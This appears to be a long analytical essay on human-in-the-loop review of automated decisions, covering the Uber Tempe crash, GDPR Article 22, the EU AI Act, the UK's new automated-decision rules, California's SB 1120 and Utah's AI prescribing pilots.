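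| 1.2 | Registers an emergency but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds its first alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes over | Turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers had occasionally encountered people doing so. The software held back braking because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily.

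*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* treats Vasquez as a scapegoat and stresses that a warning 0.2 seconds before impact left her almost no time to react. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, similarly asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. But her job was to watch the road, with or without a warning. NTSB investigators found that the street lighting was good enough to see Herzberg, and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

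While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that, according to her lawyers, the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. On either account she was not watching the road. She had the means to prevent the crash and knew what her job was, so she seems to meet both conditions for fair blame.

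Uber also made the crash more likely. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, to avoid technical conflicts. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. It also called long distraction a typical effect of relying on automation, and wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures.

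Prosecutors in Yavapai County took over the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. In a March letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* goes too far when it says that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way, because the company settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

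This makes Tempe a mixed example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was at fault and not merely nearby, but it was unfair that she alone faced punishment for a crash that Uber's decisions had also helped to cause. If Herzberg had stepped out from behind an obstacle one second before impact, even a careful driver could not have saved her, and blaming the driver would have been plainly unjust.

### How much the human can do

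*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* sorts arrangements by how much influence they give the human. It borrows from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve. The software is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, known as an oracle, and continue with the answer. The human plays the oracle. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and stopping the program doesn't count as a result. This gives three arrangements, which the paper illustrates with software that plans a driver's route:

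| Arrangement | Real questions to the human | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; she can only let the program finish or stop it | Accept or reject a single route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and her answer is the result | Choose one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps without limit | Discuss when to travel, where to stop and what to avoid as the plan develops |

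A yes-or-no signature can be either trivial monitoring or an endpoint action, depending on what happens when the human refuses to sign. If the Medicare clinician's refusal only halts the denial and leaves the request undecided, she is a trivial monitor. If her refusal means the patient gets the treatment, she is taking an endpoint action, because her answer determines the outcome.

In theory, a fixed series of questions could be replaced by a single list of options at the end, but 20 yes-or-no questions would produce more than a million options, too many for anyone to use. The mathematics therefore describes what influence an arrangement allows, but not whether a person could exercise it.

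Each arrangement has risks. A monitor has little to do, so she may get tired, trust the machine too much, or lack the courage to stop it. With an endpoint action, the outcome depends on one judgement, which the human may have to base on confusing or incomplete output. Involved interaction gives her more chances to notice errors and to supply facts or values that the software lacks. The paper argues for involved interaction on safety grounds, but acknowledges that long exchanges cause fatigue and that many small contributions may barely affect the result. It supports its position with arguments and case studies, but not with an experiment comparing the three arrangements.

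According to the paper, responsibility involves an unavoidable trade-off. When the human only gives a single approval at the end, their contribution is clear, but it is hard to see how the software reached its output. A long exchange reveals more of the process but makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake.

The trade-off is real for anyone who wants to trace causes, but it is weaker as a claim about blame. Two surgeons who operate together can share responsibility for a mistake even if nobody can separate their contributions. A clear record of who signed doesn't show that the signer knew enough to deserve blame. A reviewer who has taken part throughout may be harder to single out, but she is more likely to have understood what she was approving.

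For cases where nobody can trace the cause, the paper draws on British lawsuits over mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had breathed in asbestos at several firms, and no one could tell which exposure had caused the disease. Courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A court could similarly make a software company pay for its share of the risk. This would compensate victims without making anyone a scapegoat, but it is a poor model for punishment because a firm might pay for a harm it didn't cause.

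### Humanwashing

Companies have reason to advertise human involvement even when the human can do little. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares such advertising to greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. The paper argues that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without telling them what the human does.

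They trace part of the problem to the word "loop". A remotely controlled machine has a real loop, because information travels from the sensors to a person and her commands travel back to the machine. A decision about a loan or a treatment usually has no such return path. People also say they are keeping a colleague "in the loop" when they only mean keeping her informed. The phrase therefore blurs the difference between someone who receives information and someone who has control.

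Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask whether the human helps train the system or takes part in its actual decisions, what effect she is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. If she has no evident effect on decisions, they think the claim that a human is in the loop is probably humanwashing. They don't measure how often companies make such claims. Their concern resembles Green's charge that human oversight makes flawed systems acceptable, and the warning by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues about token review.

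The test needs some adjustment when the human is there to answer for the outcome. An auditor who signs accurate accounts may change nothing in them, yet her signature is worth something because she examined them and would have refused to sign if they were false. The contractor should be able to show that the Medicare clinician had the relevant facts and time to read them, and that it would have accepted her refusal.

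Davidovic allows that even the appearance of control might serve a purpose. A backup driver who doesn't make a car any safer might still help pedestrians trust it. Davidovic leaves open whether this is a good reason to have a backup driver. It is a bad reason if the company also expects the driver to take the blame.

### Making the organisation liable

The obvious objection to this view is that the organisation that deploys the system could answer for the outcome instead. It chose the software, profits from it, and can usually pay more than a clinician. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Matthias now thinks closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

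Strict liability would compensate the patient without requiring proof that anyone was careless. It would also put pressure on those best able to prevent the next accident. After the Tempe crash, Uber made changes that were beyond Vasquez's control, even though she could have watched the road. It restored the second crew member, began to monitor drivers' attention in real time, and kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on.

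Liability gives a contractor a reason to fix its errors only if enough of the people it harms claim compensation. Suppose a contractor's software wrongly refuses 1,000 patients a year, each of whom loses $10,000, and the contractor could halve the errors by spending $2 million. If it had to compensate everyone, the improvement would save it $5 million, so it would pay for the improvement. If only one patient in ten claimed, the improvement would save it $500,000, and paying compensation would be cheaper than fixing the software. Patients who don't know they were wrongly refused can't claim, so someone outside the contractor would also need to check its refusals.

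Apology and punishment are harder to transfer to an organisation. A company can issue a statement, but the patient may want to hear from a person who knows what happened and regrets it. A court can fine a company but can't imprison it, and the shareholders who bear the cost may have had no part in the decision. So there is still a reason to want an individual to answer for the outcome, but it needn't be the reviewer. An executive who decides to use one driver instead of two, or to give clinicians two minutes per file, has more control over the number of errors than anyone who reviews a single case.

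Matthias might object that such an executive knows only statistics. In the lift example, he argues that knowing how reliable lifts are in general doesn't settle who is responsible when a particular one fails. But people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't foresee whom it will harm. An executive who knows that the software wrongly refuses one patient in a hundred, and uses it without giving patients a workable way to appeal, can fairly be held responsible for that choice.

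For Medicare, this could mean that the contractor pays for wrongful refusals and a named medical director answers for the software's known error rate and the clinicians' workload. A clinician would answer only for mistakes she could have found in the file in the time she had. If she had the notes and an hour to read them but ignored them, it would be fair to blame her as well.

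## What the law requires of the human

Laws differ in what they would require of the contractor in the Medicare example. A weak rule would require only that the clinician sign before a denial takes effect. A stricter rule would also require that she have the authority, training and time to refuse. The strictest would require her to investigate the case herself and let her findings affect the result. Legislators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California have mixed these requirements and don't always make clear whether the human is there to catch errors, to hear the patient or to answer for the outcome.

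### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Legal effects include being refused a social benefit, and similarly significant effects include having an online credit application automatically refused.

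The right has exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health.

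Article 22 therefore involves humans at two points. It doesn't apply if a human takes part in the decision. Otherwise, a human may have to step in afterwards, when the affected person objects. The human who steps in afterwards is there to hear that person, but the purpose of the one who takes part in the decision is less clear. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone. That history fits the idea that people are owed a human decision better than the idea that humans make fewer mistakes. Article 22 also doesn't require evidence that the human improves the decision.

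In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful for a decision to fall outside Article 22. It must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers the relevant data. A signature is therefore not enough, though the article's wording alone might allow it. The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The article appears not to have been amended so far, since Rijo, writing in October 2026, still presents the original rule as the law and says only that the Commission "tried" to change the reading.

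The Dutch data protection authority applied the prohibition in August 2026, when it fined Uber almost €825 million. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the practice and appealed the fine. The authority's deputy chair, quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Because the authority found that the decisions were fully automated, the case doesn't show how much human review would have been enough.

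### When a score is already a decision

A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

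So Article 22 can still apply to earlier steps in a process that ends with a human decision. This matters because a loan officer may sincerely believe she is using her own judgement while following the score almost every time. But the court didn't say how much reliance is too much, and a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that she relied on the score.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what the affected person can learn (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be. If the credit agency wants to protect a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority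 or court, which weighs the agency's interest against hers. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

This explanation is for the person who wants to contest the decision. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason that the software generated afterwards. If the same standard applied to the Medicare patient, she could learn that a record of physical therapy would have changed the result, and then send one in. The ruling doesn't require anyone to show the explanation to the clinician.

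### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software for hiring, for credit scoring and for deciding who qualifies for public benefits, including healthcare, on behalf of public authorities. European software that did the same job as Medicare's would probably count as high-risk. These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

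Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it states the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Evidence that reviewers often miss errors is therefore relevant to whether a system complies.

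Human overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations to a human decision-maker. A developer might try to meet this modest demand with a paragraph in the manual or a notice on the screen, but a reviewer who knows about the bias can still be affected by it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time for each case, but the article sets no minimum time. It also doesn't require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Article 13 requires developers to make the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that include the system's level of accuracy.

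Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must think it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a human took part in the decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 doesn't. A European patient in the Medicare patient's position could use it even if a clinician had studied her file for an hour.

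### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain why Articles 22 and 14 require different things. In their terms, a human is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective decision without her contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them.

If the Medicare software issues a denial only after the clinician signs, she is a gate, even if she signs carelessly. If the denial goes out after 24 hours unless she objects, she is a switch. When she forgets to look at a file, the patient is left waiting in the first case, but the denial goes out in the second. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known ten-level scale of automation puts approval at level 5 and a time-limited veto just above it at level 6, although the human's role changes completely between them.

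They read Article 22 as requiring human approval before a decision takes effect, and Article 14 as requiring a person who can intervene effectively. To count as an overseer, a person must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so that she substantially reduces the risks. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case but never exercises judgement is not an overseer. The table applies this distinction to four ways of handling denials, assuming that EU law governed them and the Article 14 duties were already in force.

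| Arrangement | Article 22: is the decision solely automated? | Article 14: is there effective oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician must sign but hardly reads the file | No on the wording alone, yes on the authorities' reading | No |
| The denial goes out unless a trained clinician objects within 24 hours | Probably yes, if she doesn't examine the case | Possibly, if she has time to monitor the cases |
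| A trained clinician reads the file and decides | No | Probably, if she can also recognise malfunctions |
| A team audits a sample of past denials each week and can suspend the software | Yes | Doubtful by itself, because the denials have already taken effect |

Baum and Laux conclude that a well-designed switch may protect people better than a careless gate. This is right if the aim is to prevent harm. But an overseer who watches a thousand denials, finds nothing unusual and lets them through may have done her job well even though nobody has considered any particular patient's circumstances. Someone who thinks patients are owed that consideration would prefer the gate, provided the person who signs actually considers each case.

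The distinction also fits the two articles imperfectly. The authorities read Article 22 as requiring the human to have authority and competence as well as to be present. Under Article 14, in general, no one may act on a match from software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 14's warning about automation bias mainly concerns people who make the decision themselves, using a system's recommendation.

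Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both gate and switch, but think this creates a conflict, because a clinician who must approve each case before it proceeds is part of the process she is supposed to watch. They propose that someone independent look for patterns across many decisions, or that the system show her where her judgements differ from an independent benchmark. They also ask whether a reviewer could have reached the same judgement without the system, which neither article requires anyone to check. If months of use have taught her to see risk as the software does, she may be poorly placed to notice its mistakes, even when she overrides it.

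### The United Kingdom's new test

The UK kept Article 22 after it left the EU, and replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions to software, as long as they tell the affected person about the decision and let her make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. They now need one of the old exceptions only if the decision uses sensitive data, such as medical records. An organisation using software like Medicare's would still need the patient's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with either a contract or a legal basis.

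Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parallel rules for the police, in the Data Protection Act 2018, use the same test but cover only decisions with adverse effects. The police may omit the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement. This review partly makes up for the chance to object that the affected person may not have had. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether certain kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

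ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), in which ADM stands for automated decision-making, the human should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
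- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The human has to do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee for repeated lateness. A human is meaningfully involved if a manager looks at the records and then decides to issue a warning. A bank whose software sets credit limits doesn't meet this standard if a person looks only when a customer complains.

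Spot checks aren't enough either, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The requirement makes more sense if each person is owed some human attention than if the aim is to catch errors. Reviewing 100 sampled files for ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, the same as reviewing 6,000 for ten seconds each, but may reveal a fault that the quicker reviews would miss.

The ICO's criteria require more than a signature, but they cover the reviewer's powers and attention, not her ability to tell whether a recommendation is right. The medical students who gave up the right drug because of a rationale had full control over their answers and had read the facts of the case. With some training on the system's limits, they could meet every criterion and still make the same mistake.

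The guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and ICO listed the final version among its planned publications for "Winter 2026". On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The previous guidance remains available, but ICO wrote it for the old Article 22.

### What employers called decision support

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they use software to choose between job applicants. Most thought their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, usually without the safeguards the law requires. The findings can't show how common the problem is, because the employers volunteered and the ICO neither audited them nor looked at what happened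 to applicants.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager whose software marks each applicant red, amber or green. She was trained to review everyone, but in practice she reads the green applications, perhaps some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though she clicked the button herself. Her attention goes mostly to applicants the software already favours, with almost none for those who might need a human to notice a mistake.

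Employers can either make sure a human is meaningfully involved in the decision about every applicant, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects many to choose the safeguards, because the standard for involvement is high. The workload is another reason to expect this. One company in ICO's *Key findings* received about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If a recruiter spent five minutes on each, the first stage would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work.

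For applicants, openly automated rejection with a right to human review could be better than a glance from a manager. They would know that software had rejected them and could ask a person to look again. But the human would see only the cases of people who objected, and Huq warns that these may not be the people with the strongest claims.

The findings also cast doubt on official estimates of how often software decides alone. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the draft's likely effects, cites a 2024 survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making. It suggests the figure is low because many systems keep a human involved. It also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its output. But most of the recruiters also thought they had humans involved,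 and ICO disagreed. Surveys like these can't distinguish organisations that mistake a rubber stamp for human review from those whose staff read every file.

### California's rule for health insurers

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some laws reserve particular decisions for professionals. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since 1 January 2025, deals with decisions similar to those in the Medicare example. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so. The act covers health plans and insurers that the state regulates, so it doesn't apply to Medicare's own trial.

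The law requires the professional to look at the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A clinician who signed after reading only the software's reason would not comply. This is a duty to examine the case, whereas Article 14 requires only that the overseer be able to intervene. But the law doesn't set a minimum time for each file or require the professional to form an opinion before seeing the software's recommendation, so a bad reason could still persuade a careful reviewer.

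The ban covers only decisions that go against the patient, so software may still approve a request by itself. An insurer can automate approvals and have its clinicians review the rest. If wrongly refusing care is worse than wrongly paying for it, this is a sensible way to use a limited number of reviewers. A denial also takes the insurer more effort than an approval, which gives it a reason not to deny too readily.

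California law also serves the other purposes. When an insurer refuses care, it must give the patient the clinical reasons and the criteria it used, and give her doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then question someone who is supposed to have read the file. Nothing in Article 14 comes as close to making a person answer for the decision. The insurer must also periodically review the software's performance and make the software available for inspection, but the act does not require it to test whether the professionals catch the software's errors.

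### Where the rules rely on explanations

Several of these rules are based on the idea that reviewers do better when they understand the system's output. Article 13 of the AI Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output. Article 14 mentions the tools available for interpreting it, and under the ICO's draft, reviewers are expected to understand the system's logic. This seems reasonable, because nobody can sensibly reject a score without knowing what it means. However, the experiments on written rationales mostly tested the effect of reading an argument for a score, which is different from knowing what the score means.

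The ICO gave more specific advice in 2019. According to the law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2019), it told designers to consider providing a confidence score with each output or using LIME, a method that explains individual outputs. It said either "could help a human reviewer". Bansal and colleagues later found no benefit from adding explanations to a confidence score. The ICO also suggested telling reviewers how often the system could be wrong. That may be the best of these suggestions, provided the figure is current. In the heart-sounds study, it was not.

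The AI Act doesn't require an explanation for every output. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". If adding a fluent rationale to each recommendation makes the overseer accept both right and wrong recommendations more often, as it did with the medical students, it increases the automation bias that Article 14 warns about. A developer may nonetheless think the rationale helps with compliance, since it gives the overseer something to interpret. The articles don't require developers to test whether a rationale has this effect on acceptance.

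Article 86 and the ruling in C-203/22 rest on a safer assumption, because the affected person often knows things about her case that the reviewer doesn't know and that aren't in the software's data. If the explanation is "no record of physical therapy," the clinician can check it only against the file, but the patient remembers whether she went.

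## What a required human adds when the AI alone is more accurate

Suppose software approves or refuses 10,000 claims for medical treatment and gets 9,500 of them right. The law requires a clinician to review every decision before it takes effect. She corrects 100 of the software's 500 errors (20%) but also reverses 190 of its 9,500 right decisions (2%), which leaves 9,410 right decisions.

Now suppose the contractor attaches a fluent explanation to every recommendation, which makes her half as likely to override the software, whether it is right or wrong.

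| Per 10,000 claims | Errors corrected | Right decisions reversed | Right in the end | Agreement with the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer without explanations | 100 | 190 | 9,410 | 97.1% |
| Reviewer with explanations | 50 | 95 | 9,455 | 98.6% |
| Reviewer who always agrees | 0 | 0 | 9,500 | 100% |

The explanations add 45 right decisions without helping her tell good recommendations from bad ones. More persuasive explanations would add more, and the total would reach 9,500 if she always agreed. In a case like this, a contractor that cares only about accuracy will pick the explanations that give the reviewer the least influence over decisions. Explanations that improved her discernment would raise accuracy further. If she caught 40% of the errors and reversed only 1% of the right decisions, the total would be 9,605, but few of the explanations in the experiments had such an effect.

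The clinician in this example is ten times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. But the AI makes 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so about two thirds of her overrides are mistakes.

The reviewer could still be worth having if the errors she corrects are worse than the ones she introduces. Her review does more good than harm only if they are more than 1.9 times as bad. The explanations halve the net effect of her review, whether good or harmful, so explanations of this kind improve outcomes only where she was making them worse. Anyone who still wants to require a reviewer in those cases must want her for some reason other than better outcomes.

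### What remains if she always agrees

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that a system can avoid harm and still lack legitimacy. To be legitimate, a decision must also follow proper procedures, respond to the people it affects and be answerable to public or professional norms. The paper concludes that human review and a way to object would matter even if AI were more reliable. That may be true, but a reviewer who always agrees with the AI might not help a decision meet any of these requirements for legitimacy.

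The patient still gets a considered decision if the clinician studies the file herself and reaches the same conclusion as the software. But that takes time, and the contractor usually buys the software to save time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that a reviewer can spot an error in a general-purpose AI's analysis only if she already knows the right analysis or works it out herself. The paper therefore calls it incoherent to expect both the labour savings of automation and the safety of human judgement.

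This goes too far about catching errors, because some answers, such as a route through a maze, are much easier to check than to find. It is more convincing about consideration. A clinician can catch a wrong refusal in ten seconds by finding one document, without learning much about the patient. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, 10,000 claims take about 1,670 hours. A contractor that allows the clinician one minute per claim saves 1,500 of those hours but gives up most of the consideration.

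It is also doubtful that she can fairly be held responsible for the outcome. She has some control and knowledge if she is free to refuse and the file shows the mistake. But if her employer tells her, truthfully, that reviewers who always agree get the best results, and she follows a policy of always agreeing, she will approve all 500 errors. Whoever adopted that policy should then be held responsible for them.

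She might still count as meaningfully involved in law, because she could meet all of the UK regulator's draft criteria without ever disagreeing with the AI. If her employer ordered her to agree, she would lose her discretion and her involvement would no longer count, but the employer could get the same result with very persuasive explanations and still meet the criteria.

### The judge who agrees with every memo

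The best defence of reviewers who always agree with the AI is that they may still be using their judgement. Many judges have a clerk research a case and write a memo on how to decide it. If the clerk is very good, the judge may agree with every memo for a year, and nobody would say that the clerk had decided the cases. The same could be true if an AI wrote the memos. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) reports that US Supreme Court justice Elena Kagan said Anthropic's model Claude did "an exceptional job" on an extremely difficult question about a defendant's right to confront witnesses. A judge who tested each step of such an analysis before adopting it would still have decided the case.

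A judge who signs a memo has judged the case only if they would have disagreed had the memo been wrong. Suppose two judges sign the same 30 sound memos, but only one of them would have sent back a memo that misstated a precedent. Only that judge has judged the cases, although both have identical records.

The test should cover only errors that a competent person could find with the material and time available. If the therapy clinic never sent its notes, even a careful clinician would agree with the refusal. Being able to get the right answer by herself isn't enough either, because the reviewer might abandon it after seeing the advice.

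The clinician who agrees with all 10,000 decisions, including the 500 the software got wrong, fails this test unless nobody could have found any of the errors. A reviewer who caught just 1% of errors would have less than a 1% chance of missing all 500. A short run of agreement is much weaker evidence. A reviewer who catches 20% of errors and handles 40 claims a day would get about two errors a day, and would still correct nothing on about two days in three. Planted errors would show sooner whether the clinician is using her own judgment.

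The judge also differs from the claims reviewer in that she has usually read the parties' arguments, and perhaps heard them in court, so she can compare the memo with them. *Metis AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a human who approves an AI's work afterwards and one who performs the task herself, with the AI as analytical support. It argues that where legitimacy matters, the human has to perform the task herself. Many claims reviewers instead approve the AI's work afterwards, with a file, a recommendation and little time.

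The reviewer without explanations comes closest of those in the table to passing the test, but she has the lowest score. Keeping her means giving up 90 right decisions in every 10,000 so that a person's judgement can change the result. That could be reasonable when the decision is about prison, but few people would accept it for a camera refund. She also catches only one error in five, so it is doubtful that the other four patients had the benefit of her judgement. Even a reviewer who caught every error might do it by matching documents against a checklist, without listening to anyone.

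### What acceptance is worth

Some organisations might keep a human in the loop because people would otherwise refuse to use the software. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested how letting people change an algorithm's answers affects the algorithm's popularity and the accuracy of the answers. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted American high school students' percentiles in a maths test from nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background.

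Participants could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had also matched the two estimates for each student to within two percentiles. The estimate was final for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it before submitting.

| | Estimate was final | Participant could change it |
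|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the other person | 66% | 73% |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence, from 0 to 100 | 41 | 48 |

The chance to change the estimate made the model more popular and participants more confident, but it made their predictions slightly less accurate. All three differences are statistically significant.

Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't simply approving what they saw. However, they changed only 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to these bad estimates. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to serve as an "emergency brake". But the participants saw only the information the model had used, so they had little chance of recognising a student who had done much better or worse than it would suggest. A teacher who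 knew the student might have noticed. The result is still relevant to the many workplaces where reviewers see only the information the software used.

In this experiment the extra acceptance did not improve accuracy, because the model and the other person were equally good. It would help more if people who rejected the software made much worse decisions without it. To illustrate with the percentages above, suppose 66% of offices would adopt the claims software without a reviewer and 73% with one. If the offices that reject it get 80% of claims right, overall accuracy is 89.9% without review and 90.3% with it. If they get 90% right, overall accuracy is 93.3% without review and 93.0% with it. So a reviewer who lowers the software's accuracy can still raise overall accuracy if offices that reject the software do badly enough without it. This benefit lasts only as long as some offices would refuse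 the software without her.

The acceptance of people affected by decisions is harder to justify in this way. Sele and Chugunova's participants were choosing a tool for themselves, whereas a patient may accept a refusal because she assumes a clinician would have stopped a mistake. According to Wilson and colleagues, online claims that a human in the loop automatically assures oversight and better performance are so pervasive that they dominate AI-generated search summaries of the subject. If the reviewer stops few mistakes, a patient who believes such claims may not make an appeal she would have won.

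Most of the participants wanted human monitoring of important algorithmic decisions. The average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Sele and Chugunova can't say whether participants were unaware that monitoring lowered accuracy or were willing to accept the loss. An agency could find out by telling people how much accuracy is lost. If patients knew that human review led to 90 fewer correct decisions in every 10,000 and still wanted it, that would be a good reason to keep it.

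### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing what happens when physicians gradually stop approving each decision. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions, according to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). In April the board called for the programme's immediate suspension. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment.

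State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They refused to suspend the programme because a physician was still reviewing every refill. The same letter describes a later phase in which physicians would check only a random sample. Reviewing every refill made the first phase easier to defend, but the state has to justify the later phase with what it learns from the first.

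In October Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different schedule from the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Trade press account | State's account |
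|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily afterwards | The AI prescribes, and physicians review the prescriptions weekly afterwards |
| 3 | Physicians review a sample weekly | Physicians review a sample of at least 10% monthly |

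On either account, a physician in the first stage can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. In the second stage, she can only correct it afterwards, and in the third, most patients will have no physician review their case unless they ask. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, complains that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

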